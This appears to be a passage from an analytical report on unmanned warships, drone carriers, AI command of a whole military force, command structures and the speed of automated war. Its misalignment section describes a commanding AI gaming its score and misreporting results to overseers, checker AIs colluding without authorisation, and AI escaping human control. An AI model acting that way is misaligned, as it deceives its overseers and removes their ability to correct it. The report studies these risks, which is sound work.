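| USS *Theodore Roosevelt* (United States) | No | A few. The MQ-25A is an unarmed tanker drone that refuels crewed fighters |

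China's two ships are easy to confuse because people call both drone carriers. *Zhu Hai Yun*, which entered service in 2023, is a research ship of about 2,000 tonnes. *Sichuan*, which began sea trials in November 2025, is an assault ship about 20 times as heavy that also carries troops and landing craft. China has automated much of the navigation on *Zhu Hai Yun* and wants to fly large drones from *Sichuan*, but neither ship combines automated navigation with large drones.

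*Anadolu* became a drone carrier partly because the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019. Turkey had intended to fly F-35 fighters from the ship. A TB3 drone first took off from the ship and landed on it in November 2024.

*Shahid Bagheri* joined the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards in February 2025 and lasted about a year. American forces hit it in early March 2026, days after the war began, and US Central Command reported that it was on fire. Removing the crew would have saved lives, but the ship, at about 240 metres long, would have been just as easy to find.

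In August 2026 *Theodore Roosevelt* became the first American carrier with a built-in control centre for the MQ-25A drone, according to Barrett (2026), in *USS Theodore Roosevelt becomes first carrier with built-in Unmanned Air Warfare Center*. The drone will let fighters fly further, so for now its purpose is to support pilots rather than replace them. But Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Navy Sounds Like It Now Wants The Air Combat Drone*, think the Navy again wants an armed carrier drone like the X-47B, which it dropped about a decade ago.

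The closest match to the scenario is Ukraine's naval drones, unmanned boats a few metres long and much smaller than any of these ships. In January 2025 Ukraine reported that these boats had carried FPV drones towards the coast and launched them at Russian air defences. People steered both the boats and the FPV drones remotely, and each boat could carry only a few drones.

### The sinking of the Simpson

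In September 2025, during the multinational exercise UNITAS in the Atlantic, the US Navy launched four aerial drones and one unmanned boat from USS Cooperstown, a littoral combat ship, which is a small warship with a light crew. The target was the former USS Simpson, a frigate the Navy had retired ten years earlier. The drones made three strikes, which Defense One's *The Navy used drones to sink a retired warship* (2026) describes as part of the live-fire attacks that sank the frigate.

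Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026) drops the qualification and credits the drones with sinking the *Simpson*. The Dignified Rant (2026), a personal blog, rightly objects that they only helped. The ship was also stationary and undefended, with nobody aboard to put out fires or stop leaks, so the exercise gives little idea of how many drones it would take to sink a working frigate.

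Staff at a maritime operations centre ashore did most of the coordinating, with some senior officers afloat. A robotics coordinator in the centre tracked each unmanned system and the events it took part in. According to Small Wars Journal, such arrangements are likely to change how many people warships need. That seems plausible for planning and supervision, but *Cooperstown* still had a crew to operate the ship, and teams looked after the individual drones. Afterwards the Navy wanted more people on board and suggested a dedicated robotics officer, because nobody there had been in charge of all the robots.

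Routine problems limited the flying. Drones had to share the air and compete for deck space with crewed aircraft, and the commander paused most flights for several days because of suspected radio interference. A ship without people would have fewer crewed aircraft to avoid, but it would still face interference. Small Wars Journal also reports that an onboard data centre processed images of more than 20 ships, but the Navy says delays and a hurricane kept the equipment from processing much of the data.

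During a US Navy sinking exercise in July 2026, two remotely piloted boats exploded at the waterline of the former USS Peleliu, which missiles had already damaged, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Deploys Ukraine-Style Kamikaze Sea Drones During Pacific SINKEX* (2026). The same month, three unmanned Corsair boats struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Iranian naval base of Bandar Abbas. This was the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat, according to Defense News' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026).

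### Getting the aircraft back

Launching drones from an empty ship is much easier than recovering them. Drones can land by themselves, as the X-47B, an experimental jet, did on an American carrier in 2013. But sailors then moved it away and prepared the deck for the next aircraft.

Suppose 20 drones return to an unmanned carrier with enough fuel for 30 minutes and land one a minute. The fifth breaks its landing gear and blocks the runway. If a robot needs half an hour to drag it clear, the remaining 15 run out of fuel and fall into the sea. Sailors with a tractor or a crane might clear the runway in a few minutes. Smaller drones that land vertically on separate pads wouldn't depend on a single runway, but drones that hover usually have less range.

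The drones then need charging or refuelling, new weapons and repairs. A robot can plug in a charger or swap a standard battery. Fitting a bomb is harder, because the robot has to line it up on a rolling ship, connect it and remove the safety pins. Repairs are probably the hardest. A chipped propeller, a camera covered in salt and a cracked wing each need a different fix, and robots already fail at this kind of improvised work in factories on land.

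One-way drones may be cheaper than reusable ones. A LUCAS costs about $35,000 and flies once. If the enemy shoots down one in five drones on each mission, a hypothetical $100,000 reusable drone flies five missions on average, at $20,000 each before weapons and repairs. If half are lost each time, the cost rises to $50,000 per mission. At these prices, the reusable drone is cheaper only if losses stay below 35 percent per mission, and Ukraine was shooting down 80 percent of Russia's jet drones by December 2026. An unmanned carrier therefore makes more sense as a launcher for one-way drones, with a few reusable scouts.

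An unmanned missile carrier needs no runway. Sailors or dockworkers load sealed launchers in port, and the ship returns when the launchers are empty. The unmanned ship *Ranger* test-fired a large missile from a container in 2021. Serco's models show *Defiant* with one launcher for four missiles, so it would take 32 such ships to carry as many missiles as one of the Navy's old cruisers. A nearby destroyer could use *Defiant*'s missiles as extra ammunition, though Serco assumes that a person will always approve the shot.

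Drones are lighter than those missiles, but delivering them in large numbers would still take many ships. If each drone and its share of the launcher weighed 200 kg, *Defiant* could carry 300 within its 60-tonne cargo limit, and probably fewer, because drones are bulky and could fill the deck before reaching that weight. For a war 3,000 nautical miles from port, the round trip at 15 knots takes nearly 17 days, or about 18 with loading. At 300 drones per ship, launching 10,000 a day, the low end of Ferguson's plan for Iran, would take 600 ships. The US Navy hopes to have up to 30 medium unmanned vessels in the Indo-Pacific by 2030. Used only for this, all 30 could deliver 500 drones a day.

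Six larger ships carrying 6,000 tonnes each could replace all 600. The US Navy can remotely operate a 564-foot former destroyer while test weapons attack it (NAVSEA, 2025), so size alone does not prevent remote control. But losing one of the six ships would cut deliveries by a sixth, and an enemy with good aircraft can find a large ship quickly, as happened with *Shahid Bagheri*.

### Fire and boarding

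Having no crew can help a ship deal with fire. On a crewed ship, carbon dioxide can put out an engine-room fire but would also suffocate anyone inside, so sailors check that everyone has left before they release it. An unmanned ship can release it immediately, or keep some compartments permanently filled with nitrogen so that most fires can't start.

Neither gas works well on the cargo, because damaged lithium batteries heat themselves and can reignite hours later, and explosives carry their own oxygen. Automatic sprinklers can cool both as long as the pipes and pumps survive, but a missile hit may destroy them. On a crewed ship, sailors would then run hoses from elsewhere, brace damaged walls and throw ammunition overboard. The realistic option for a small unmanned ship is to let it burn, which is acceptable if the navy has hundreds of them but would be very expensive for a ship the size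 of *Sichuan*.

Uncrewed vessels can also be seized, and some already have been. In 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it five days later. In 2022 Iranian ships twice seized small American sail-powered drones, releasing them only after US warships arrived. Those vessels weighed a few tonnes at most. Towing away *Defiant* would take a bigger ship, but there would be no crew aboard to resist.

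DARPA wants the design to resist tampering, and a ship could lock its hatches, erase its software or sink itself if strangers came aboard. It could also shoot at them on the orders of a supervisor thousands of kilometres away, who might not be able to tell pirates or enemy marines from fishermen through a wet camera. A crewed escort is safer and protects the cargo, but it puts people back in the area the unmanned ship was meant to keep them out of.

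### Whether an unmanned ship is a warship

Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry that state's markings, be commanded by a commissioned officer and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The United States has not joined the convention but accepts most of its rules as customary law.

An unmanned ship can easily meet the conditions on ownership and markings, but lawyers disagree about whether it can meet the condition on crew. On a generous reading, an officer ashore can command the ship and the sailors at the consoles are its crew. Read literally, the condition excludes any ship with nobody on board, even if people supervise it remotely. The case for treating *Seahawk* as a warship is stronger than for the carriers in the scenario, because naval personnel supervise it. If an AI system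 gave all the orders, there would be no crew even at the consoles, and it would be hard to identify the officer in command.

This matters less in peacetime, because the convention also protects other government ships on non-commercial service, so another state may not simply seize an unmanned naval vessel, whatever its exact status. It matters more in war, because under the traditional rule only warships may carry out attacks at sea. That rule dates back to the 1856 ban on privateers, private ships that governments had licensed to attack their enemies. A government could reply that an unmanned boat is a weapon of the ship or base that controls it. That is a reasonable description of the boats that exploded against the *Peleliu*, but an odd one for a ship that sails alone for months and carries hundreds of weapons.

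Warring states must also take all possible measures after a battle to search for shipwrecked people, including the enemy's. A ship without a crew can't lift an unconscious sailor out of the water. Unmanned boats can help people who can climb aboard, as an unmanned Corsair did in the summer of 2026 when it rescued the pilot and gunner of a helicopter that came down in the Strait of Hormuz, but *Defiant* would have no room for them.

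## One AI system in command of the whole force

In the scenario, one AI system gives orders to the factories, ships and swarms, though each could run on separate control software. Today, intelligence officers find targets, a navy moves its ships, and a procurement agency orders drones from companies that decide how to build them. News of a problem at the front can take weeks to get from one of these organisations to the next.

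### What the system would decide

A government would presumably still set the aims of the war. Below that level, the system would have to make at least five kinds of decision, at very different speeds.

| Decision | Information it needs | Orders it sends | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to attack | Reports from drones and satellites, intercepted radio signals, the number of drones in range | Ranked targets, and limits on where and when swarms may attack | Every few seconds or minutes |
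| Where ships go | Position, fuel, cargo, weather, enemy aircraft and submarines | Routes and meetings with tankers | Every few hours |
| What factories make | Losses by type of drone, stocks of parts, loading dates | Quantities, designs and orders for parts | Daily |
| How to fix a failing design | Flight records, wreckage, test results | Trials, software updates, new drawings | Every few days |
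| Whether to build drones or more factories | The likely length of the war | Construction plans | Every few months |

The system couldn't receive video from every drone. If 10,000 drones each sent video at two megabits a second, the total would be 20 gigabits a second, far more than a force under jamming could expect to get through. If each drone instead sent a 100-byte report every second, the total would be eight megabits a second, about as much as four video streams. So the drones would have to interpret their own video and report only the result, for example that an object is a lorry with 80 percent confidence, and the commanding system would seldom have the images behind the report.

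### How it would deal with a new jammer

Suppose the enemy switches on a new jammer. The force launches 400 long-range drones that morning and loses 240 on the way, when it would normally lose 80. A jammer is one possible cause, but so are a storm, better guns and a bad batch of batteries. The lost drones came from three factories and flew in good weather, which makes a bad batch or a storm unlikely. Cameras on other drones show several of the lost drones flying past their targets, which points to lost radio links rather than gunfire.

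To test whether radio use is causing the losses, the system could send 40 more drones to the same area, 20 with their radios on and 20 navigating by camera with their radios off. Suppose 12 of the drones with radios on fail to arrive, compared with four of the others. If the radios made no difference, a gap that large would occur only about 2 percent of the time. No commander would risk pilots' lives on this test, but with one-way drones at LUCAS prices it would cost $1.4 million.

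For now the drones can fly with their radios off, but then they can't coordinate with one another. A better fix is a radio that uses other frequencies. The AI system checks which modules are in stock, adapts the antenna and the housing, and sends the new design to the factory. The factory builds the first batch and loads it onto a ship in a day. At 15 knots, the ship takes just over eight days to cover the 3,000 nautical miles to the fighting. If the AI system takes half a day to diagnose the fault and approve a new design, and people would have taken five days, the whole cycle shrinks from about 14 days to ten, most of them spent sailing.

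At 10,000 launches a day, more than 80,000 drones with the old radio would already be at sea. A single system in charge of everything has an advantage here because it can, on the same day, send those ships to a coast where the enemy has no such jammer, cancel the old radios and change what the next ship loads. If the old radio can be reprogrammed, the system can send the fix by satellite instead of diverting the ships.

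The Pentagon wants to speed up the early part of this cycle. In January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, published an AI strategy that includes Open Arsenal, a project meant to turn intelligence about enemy equipment into weapons "in hours not years". That seems feasible for a software update, but not for new hardware needed an ocean away from its factory, however fast the design work goes.

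### Why armies have ranks

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, he argued that armies are divided into squads, platoons, companies and battalions mainly because human cognition is limited. One commander can't give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. Team sports have roughly five to a dozen players a side for the same reason. A football match with 100 players a side and 50 balls would have to be organised completely differently. Scharre thinks robots could manage such a match because they could all coordinate at once. People would be more like a coach on the sidelines, who can change the general guidance but can't intervene in each move. He expects this to take several decades.

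Simple arithmetic supports him. If a commander needs three minutes to brief each soldier, briefing 10,000 takes 500 hours, or three weeks without sleep. If the commander instead briefs ten people, who each brief ten more, and so on, four rounds reach all 10,000 in two hours. But more than 1,000 people must then pass on orders as part of their job, and the message may change a little each time. A computer can send 10,000 different orders in about a second, so it doesn't need ranks for this.

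But ranks also determine who takes over when a commander dies, and they put somebody near the fighting who can see that an order from headquarters no longer makes sense. A force of machines needs another way to do both.

Computing time also limits an AI commander. The standard exact method for matching drones to targets requires computation that grows with the cube of their number. For 1,000 drones, that is about a billion steps, or roughly a second on one ordinary processor. For 10,000, it takes about a quarter of an hour, by which time many of the targets will have moved. Faster methods give nearly as good an answer, and one of the simplest is to divide the force into groups and plan for each separately. This brings back a hierarchy, but with perhaps two levels rather than six.

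There is still little evidence on how many drones one person can direct. In January 2026 the Chinese military broadcast footage of one soldier directing 200 fixed-wing drones that took off from several vehicles, according to DroneXL, a trade website. Footage of a launch doesn't establish what the soldier controlled, or whether the drones could have coped with jamming and losses. The Pentagon is running a contest, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, for software that would let one operator command a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles, but it hasn't published any results, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

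### How much judgment is left for people

Scharre's argument is about coordination, while Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, address what the force should be coordinated to do. They reason that AI makes prediction easier and therefore raises the value of the good data and clear judgment that prediction has to be combined with. They conclude that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

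The argument divides a decision into four parts, which Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, summarises as data, prediction, judgment and action. In the jammer example, the flight records are the data and "a jammer probably did this" is the prediction. Judgment means choosing what to do in line with one's goals and values, such as whether to spend $1.4 million on a test or to suspend attacks for a day. The paper's abstract, which Mind Matters' *Study* (2022) reproduces, also concludes that armies that adopt AI will become more complex and that their data and judgment will become attractive targets.

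In 2022 most military AI did one narrow task, such as finding vehicles in images. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) points out that generative models do many tasks and change constantly. The best models of 2026 can plan long projects, write and test software, and compare courses of action. Given the data, such a model could probably do most of the staff work in the jammer example. So we can no longer assume that one part of judgment, working out how to reach a goal, will stay with humans, and the argument no longer holds up well on this point.

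Its argument about data has held up much better. A war plan, unlike a mathematical proof, depends on information that an enemy is trying to make wrong. Scharre gives the example of VRYAN, a 1980s Soviet computer system meant to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. The KGB judged its agents by how much information they sent in, so they sent in rubbish. A better model would have received the same rubbish. Nobody could measure VRYAN's accuracy either, because there had been no American surprise attacks to compare its predictions with.

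An AI system's ability also doesn't determine which goals it should pursue. It can work out that destroying a bridge would take 60 drones and cut off a town's food, but whether that is worth doing depends on what the government wants and what it is prepared to be responsible for. The government could write down its priorities beforehand, but it would have to anticipate an enormous number of cases, such as the enemy offering a truce while 80,000 drones are at sea.

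Kane and Chaudhry raise the more immediate problem of reliability. They cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. That benchmark dates from April 2025 and tests what models recall, so it is weak evidence about a current model reading live reports. Their other worry, automation bias, seems more serious. People tend to defer to a fluent recommendation with exact coordinates, and a more capable model will presumably make them defer more. An officer could then formally remain in the loop while contributing very little judgment.

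### Three ways to arrange command

"One AI system" could mean one program in one place that sends every order. It could also mean a hierarchy in which a top-level system instructs others on ships or in regional centres. A third possibility is a force whose units share the same goals but each decide how to pursue them.

| | One central system | Hierarchy of systems | Local control with shared goals |
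|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy cuts the links | Units finish their last orders, then stop or go home | Each group carries on under its nearest commander, whose information gets older | Units carry on, but may duplicate work or pursue goals that have changed |
| The enemy destroys a command node | The whole force loses direction unless a copy takes over | One branch loses direction until another node adopts it | The force loses that unit and little else |
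| The enemy feeds in false data | The system can check one sensor against thousands, but a deception that works misleads every unit | A mid-level system may catch the deception or pass it down its branch | Each unit is easier to fool, though the enemy must fool them separately unless they all run the same software |

In November 2026, Shephard raised the question of who commands the drones once their mothership is lost. The answer depends a lot on the kind of drone. A small drone with ten minutes of battery left is a problem only until the battery runs out, while an unmanned missile ship with enough fuel can stay at sea, armed, for weeks.

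If the central system ran only on the lost ship, the surviving units would have no commander. A copy ashore could take over by satellite, but distance makes the link less dependable. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, acknowledges that unmanned systems have proved effective in Ukraine, but has challenged people to "go try pulling that off" across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific.

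A hierarchy can have a list of deputies to take over if the flagship is lost, but a deputy can't easily tell a sunk flagship from a jammed one, because both are silent. If the deputy takes over while the flagship is only out of contact, two commanders may send the same drones in opposite directions. Large databases have the same problem, and engineers commonly solve it by letting a computer take charge only if a majority of the group agrees. Under this rule, a group of five command ships can lose any two and carry on, because three are still a majority. If the enemy sinks three, the remaining two must wait for instructions even though both still work.

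Captured ships are worse than sunk ones because they can send false messages. "The Byzantine Generals Problem", a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, implies that a group needs more than three times as many members as traitors to reach agreement. Tolerating two captured ships would therefore take seven command ships, instead of the five needed to tolerate two sunk ones. Digital signatures can lower that number, but only if messages reliably arrive on time, and jamming prevents that.

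Local control works best when a mothership is lost, because the drones already have their goals and can divide up the tasks themselves. But it makes them hard to call back. If drones stop attacking when they lose contact, the enemy can disarm them with a jammer. If they carry on, a government that has agreed to a truce can't tell them to stop. As a compromise, permission to attack could expire unless headquarters renews it. With a six-hour limit, drones that were out of contact could keep attacking for up to six hours after a truce, and six hours of jamming would disarm every drone in the jammer's area. A shorter limit would stop the drones sooner after a truce, but the enemy wouldn't have to jam them for as long to disarm them.

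A real force would probably mix all three. Central control suits factories on land, which are connected by cable and whose decisions can wait a day, but a swarm under jamming can't wait for instructions. The US Army is moving towards something like a hierarchy. Its Next Generation Command and Control programme applies AI at each level of command, according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. People still head each level, and the stated aim is "human decisions at machine speed".

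### What existing software joins together

No publicly known system connects sensors, weapons, ships and factories under one AI. The American programme that joins the most functions is the Maven Smart System, which runs on software from the company Palantir. Vision of Humanity describes how it works. Machine-learning models classify objects in the incoming data and give each possible detection a confidence score. Once someone has formally identified a target, Maven recommends weapons and ranks the ways to attack it, and an officer then authorises the strike or forwards it to someone more senior. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

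Maven could operate with less human involvement than this. Rozouvan writes in *Special Report*, for the defence publisher Janes, that parts of Palantir's software can be automated until a person only approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it.

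The programme is also spreading beyond targeting. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September 2026 it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data and was moving into logistics, supply chains and budgets. This brings data on munition shortages and on the targets for those munitions into the same software, as the jammer example requires. The programme is still far from letting the software place the factory's orders.

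More than 100,000 people use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). So far the software has given a very large staff a shared set of tools, and nothing suggests that it has made the staff unnecessary. This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's prediction that AI would make armies more complex, although military headquarters had long been growing without AI.

A newer project called Agent Network adds AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. They continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. According to the January strategy, the agents are meant for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

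It's hard to tell how well any of this works. Tucker (2026) reported in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that there was continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, including Agent Network, and had made no statement on their status by mid-August. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office leading the project became the Super Intelligence Office in November, and that outside experts were urging it to tell the public more.

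Anduril's Lattice does a related job for machines in the field. It combines data from different makers' sensors and drones into one picture and lets an operator assign tasks to them. Anduril also develops software for its factories, but there seems to be no public evidence that losses recorded in Lattice automatically change what a factory builds. Another Pentagon project, Swarm Forge, runs experiments in which elite units and technology companies look for new ways of fighting with AI, but it doesn't command anything.

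The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September 2026, is the most ambitious American attempt to connect drone designers with drone users. It would "fuse procurement with operations at scale", according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon plans to choose a nominee by 7 January 2027 for the four-star officer who will lead it, and the command should reach its first working stage by 1 October, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth also wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units, which is nearly the opposite of handing them to one central system.

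People therefore still do most of the coordinating between these systems. They choose the objectives, approve the strikes, send the ships, sign the contracts and decide which complaints from the front warrant a new design.

### When one fault reaches every unit

A mistake by a system connected to every drone could disable them all within a day, and an unmanned ship in the middle of the Pacific would have nobody aboard to repair its computers by hand. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it in little more than an hour, but many of the machines wouldn't start again until somebody removed the file in person.

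The obvious precaution is to update a few ships first and wait. That takes time, but the Pentagon's strategy calls for the latest models within 30 days of their public release and for rapid updates at every level. A wartime commander who needed to overcome enemy jamming would have an even stronger reason to update everything at once.

Another precaution is to run different control programs on different drones. Suppose an attack has a 1 percent chance of disabling any given program. If every drone runs the same program, the attack has a 1 percent chance of disabling the whole force. If ten independent programs each run a tenth of the force, the chance of losing at least one tenth rises to almost 10 percent, but the chance of losing everything is practically zero. The average loss is the same either way. Most generals would surely prefer the ten programs, because a force that has lost a tenth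 of its drones can still fight.

In practice the programs wouldn't be fully independent. Models from different companies learn from much the same data and run on similar chips, so the same decoy might fool several of them. According to Kane and Chaudhry, in May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose AI models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. Having more suppliers helps if only one company's model fails.

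An intruder could do more damage than a bug, because an intruder can choose the moment and send orders that look genuine. An internal Army memo of September 2025 rated an early prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, which uses Lattice, as "very high risk". The Army couldn't control who saw what, or verify that the software was secure. It later said it had dealt with the problems. A force that took all its orders from one source would need drones that refuse certain commands, such as one to attack their own ports, whoever appeared to have sent them.

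A *misaligned* system pursues a different goal from the one its owners intended. A badly chosen score can cause this. Suppose engineers train the commanding system to maximise hits confirmed on video for each drone it uses. It might attack lorries on open roads rather than a jammer hidden in a wood, and order the factories to build more of the drones that are good at hitting lorries. The reported results would improve every week while the force became less able to win. In an ordinary army, soldiers would complain that the jammer was still there, but this force has no soldiers at the front.

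Misalignment is harder to notice than a crash, because the commanding system also compiles the reports people would use to detect it. Separate AI systems could check its work, but they might coordinate with one another instead, as OpenAI agents did without authorisation in July 2026. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) cites a growing body of research in which agents built on well-known language models behave unpredictably and dangerously even in harmless settings. One response is to build smaller models for specific military tasks. These give users more control, but would probably be poor at commanding a whole war.

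The January strategy tells the Pentagon to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". That may be defensible for software that suggests options to an officer who can reject them. It is much less defensible for a system that commands the whole force, because a misaligned goal would affect every weapon at once. People might also misuse such a system deliberately.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that a powerful AI outside human control might be impossible to deter or threaten. The AI they have in mind would first have to acquire the means to do harm, whereas an AI commanding an unmanned force would start with an army and the factories to replace its losses. For nuclear deterrence, they recommend a wide variety of weapons that an enemy can't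 defeat in the same way. Applied to a fully unmanned force, that advice would mean keeping some weapons, and the people to use them, entirely outside the AI's control.

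## How much faster war would become

An AI commander could send an order in a second, but the weapon still has to reach its target. How much faster an attack becomes depends on how much of its time is spent on command decisions rather than on moving weapons.

| Phase of an attack | What takes the time | What AI can shorten | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Searching an area, then sorting images and signals | The sorting | A sensor has to get close enough to see the target |
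| Decision | Identifying the target, choosing a weapon, checking, approving | Nearly all of it, if no person has to approve | Any checks the government insists on |
| Movement | Loading, sailing, flying | A little, through better routes | Distance and the speed of the vehicle |
| Assessment | Getting new images and comparing them with old ones | The comparison | A sensor has to look again, often after the smoke clears |

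Suppose a headquarters takes 80 minutes to decide on a strike and the missile takes 40 minutes to reach the target. Removing the decision time cuts the total from 120 minutes to 40, so the attack is three times as fast. But if a ship must first sail 1,000 nautical miles at 20 knots, the voyage adds 50 hours, and the 80-minute decision takes up less than 3 percent of the total.

In general, if deciding takes up a share p of the whole attack, removing it makes the attack this many times as fast:

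speed-up = 1 / (1 − p)

Programmers use a version of this formula, Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains when one part of it runs faster. The formula also shows why a force gains most from fast decisions when its weapons are waiting near the enemy. If a drone is circling 100 seconds from its target and the decision to strike takes 80 minutes, the decision accounts for 98 percent of the attack's total time, and removing that delay makes the attack 49 times as fast.

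Moving targets are harder to hit. A lorry driving at 40 km/h covers 80 km in 120 minutes and still covers 27 km in 40 minutes. After either delay, the missile will hit an empty road unless a sensor follows the lorry. This problem was part of Igloo White's trouble in Laos.

### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, describe an extreme form of this idea in *On Hyperwar*, a magazine article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (2017). They define *hyperwar* as conflict in which people make almost none of the decisions in the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a standard military model of how fighters react to one another. People set broad aims, and machines plan, attack and adapt. Reactions become nearly instantaneous, and many weapons can strike the same point at once, so a small force can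 outnumber a larger one at the point of attack.

Allen and Husain illustrate this with two stories about a destroyer. In one, set in January 2018, a cyberattack blinds the ship and a drone swarm cripples it within minutes, faster than the sailors can react. In the other, set in May 2027, the ship's AI system blocks the cyberattack in microseconds and calls the crew to battle stations within ten seconds. The captain releases a swarm of defensive drones with a sweep of his hand. Afterwards he realises that nearly every step that needed a human had put the ship at risk.

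Both stories begin when the attackers are already close, and leave out how the swarm got there and who will replace it. They therefore describe only how fast the last few minutes of an attack could be. The article also claims that robotic forces would need only energy and ammunition, which looks optimistic given *Defiant*'s winter of repairs and modifications.

Husain was more cautious in an interview with C4ISRNET (2017). He expected people to keep the decision to start a war. He warned that giving up human control too soon would compromise safety, but that keeping too much would leave an army exposed to an enemy that could decide and act faster.

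The *battlefield singularity* is the point at which people can no longer keep up with combat. In 2016 Chen Hanghui, of the Army Command College in Nanjing, wrote that combat would accelerate until the human brain couldn't cope and people had to hand most decisions to machines. Bariiev (2025), in *The Singularity Warfare*, attributes the passage to China's defence ministry, but the footnote names Chen, so it is safer to treat it as one military academic's forecast than as Chinese policy. Scharre, who uses the same term, wrote in a passage Bariiev quotes that AI-directed swarming across a whole battlefield was "likely decades away, if at all".

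### When faster beats better

Scharre doesn't think armies want to reach that point. He told Rodriguez that senior American officers generally want to keep humans in the loop, although official policy doesn't require it. He worries that they will have little choice if an enemy's machines are faster in battle. Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, once asked how the United States would respond to a rival whose machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

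How much a faster decision helps depends on distance. Suppose two armed drones meet at close range. One fires every two seconds and hits 60 percent of the time, while the other waits 20 seconds for a person's approval and hits 90 percent of the time. By the time the approval arrives, the faster drone has fired about ten times, and the chance that every shot missed is about one in 10,000. If the two sides are instead 40 minutes' flight apart and have one missile each, both missiles are in the air long before either lands, so the 20-second delay hardly matters and the more accurate side has the advantage.

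The pressure to remove people is therefore strong for ships under attack and for swarms fighting each other, but much weaker for long-range strikes. A government could require human approval for an attack on a distant bridge without losing much. This fits Scharre's view that armies can choose how they automate and that finding the best use for a technology matters more than having it first.

### The crash that a five-second pause stopped

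Scharre compares the race for speed to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within milliseconds. On 6 May 2010, such trading contributed to the *flash crash*. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by about 600 points in five minutes, bringing its loss for the day to nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 percent. It regained most of the 600 points within about 20 minutes.

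American regulators traced the start of the 2010 flash crash to an investment company that used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures, contracts that track share prices. The program sold in proportion to how much trading there was, regardless of price. High-frequency programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the trading, so the first program sold even faster. This could happen without any program malfunctioning. In one stretch of 14 seconds, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more.

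Then an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and the futures price began to recover. Some shares kept falling for a few more minutes, and a few sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Rules for halting the whole stock market had existed since the crash of 1987, but the fall in 2010 was too small to trigger them. Within weeks, regulators added *circuit breakers* for individual stocks, which paused trading for five minutes if a large company's share price moved 10 percent within five minutes. They later replaced these with limits on how far a price can move, and lowered the threshold for halting the whole market to a 7 percent fall.

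Scharre argues that nobody can call a timeout like this in a war. An exchange can impose a pause because every trade goes through it and every trader has to obey. If one army pauses, the other can use the time to attack. Nor can anyone undo a strike that has killed people, the way an exchange can cancel trades. A government can limit only its own weapons, for example with permissions that expire. The speed at which weapons could react doesn't by itself show that a flash war is likely.

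### Machines that already fire first

One small part of war, the defence of ships against missiles, has run at machine speed since the 1980s. A ship's radar can detect a missile flying five metres above the sea at roughly 28 km. The missile arrives about 93 seconds later at 300 metres a second, or 31 seconds later at three times that speed. A crew could perhaps approve one shot in that time, but not separate shots at a dozen missiles coming from different directions. Warships therefore have an automatic mode that detects and shoots down incoming missiles once someone switches it on. Scharre notes that crews have seldom used these modes in combat.

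The Patriot, a land-based system, provided some of that experience during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In March an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both men on board. In April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Both times the system had classified a friendly jet as an enemy missile. The crew that fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide.

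The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriots' procedures were largely automatic and that the army had taught crews to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the campaign, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The two losses amounted to about one fatal mistake per 20,000 friendly flights.

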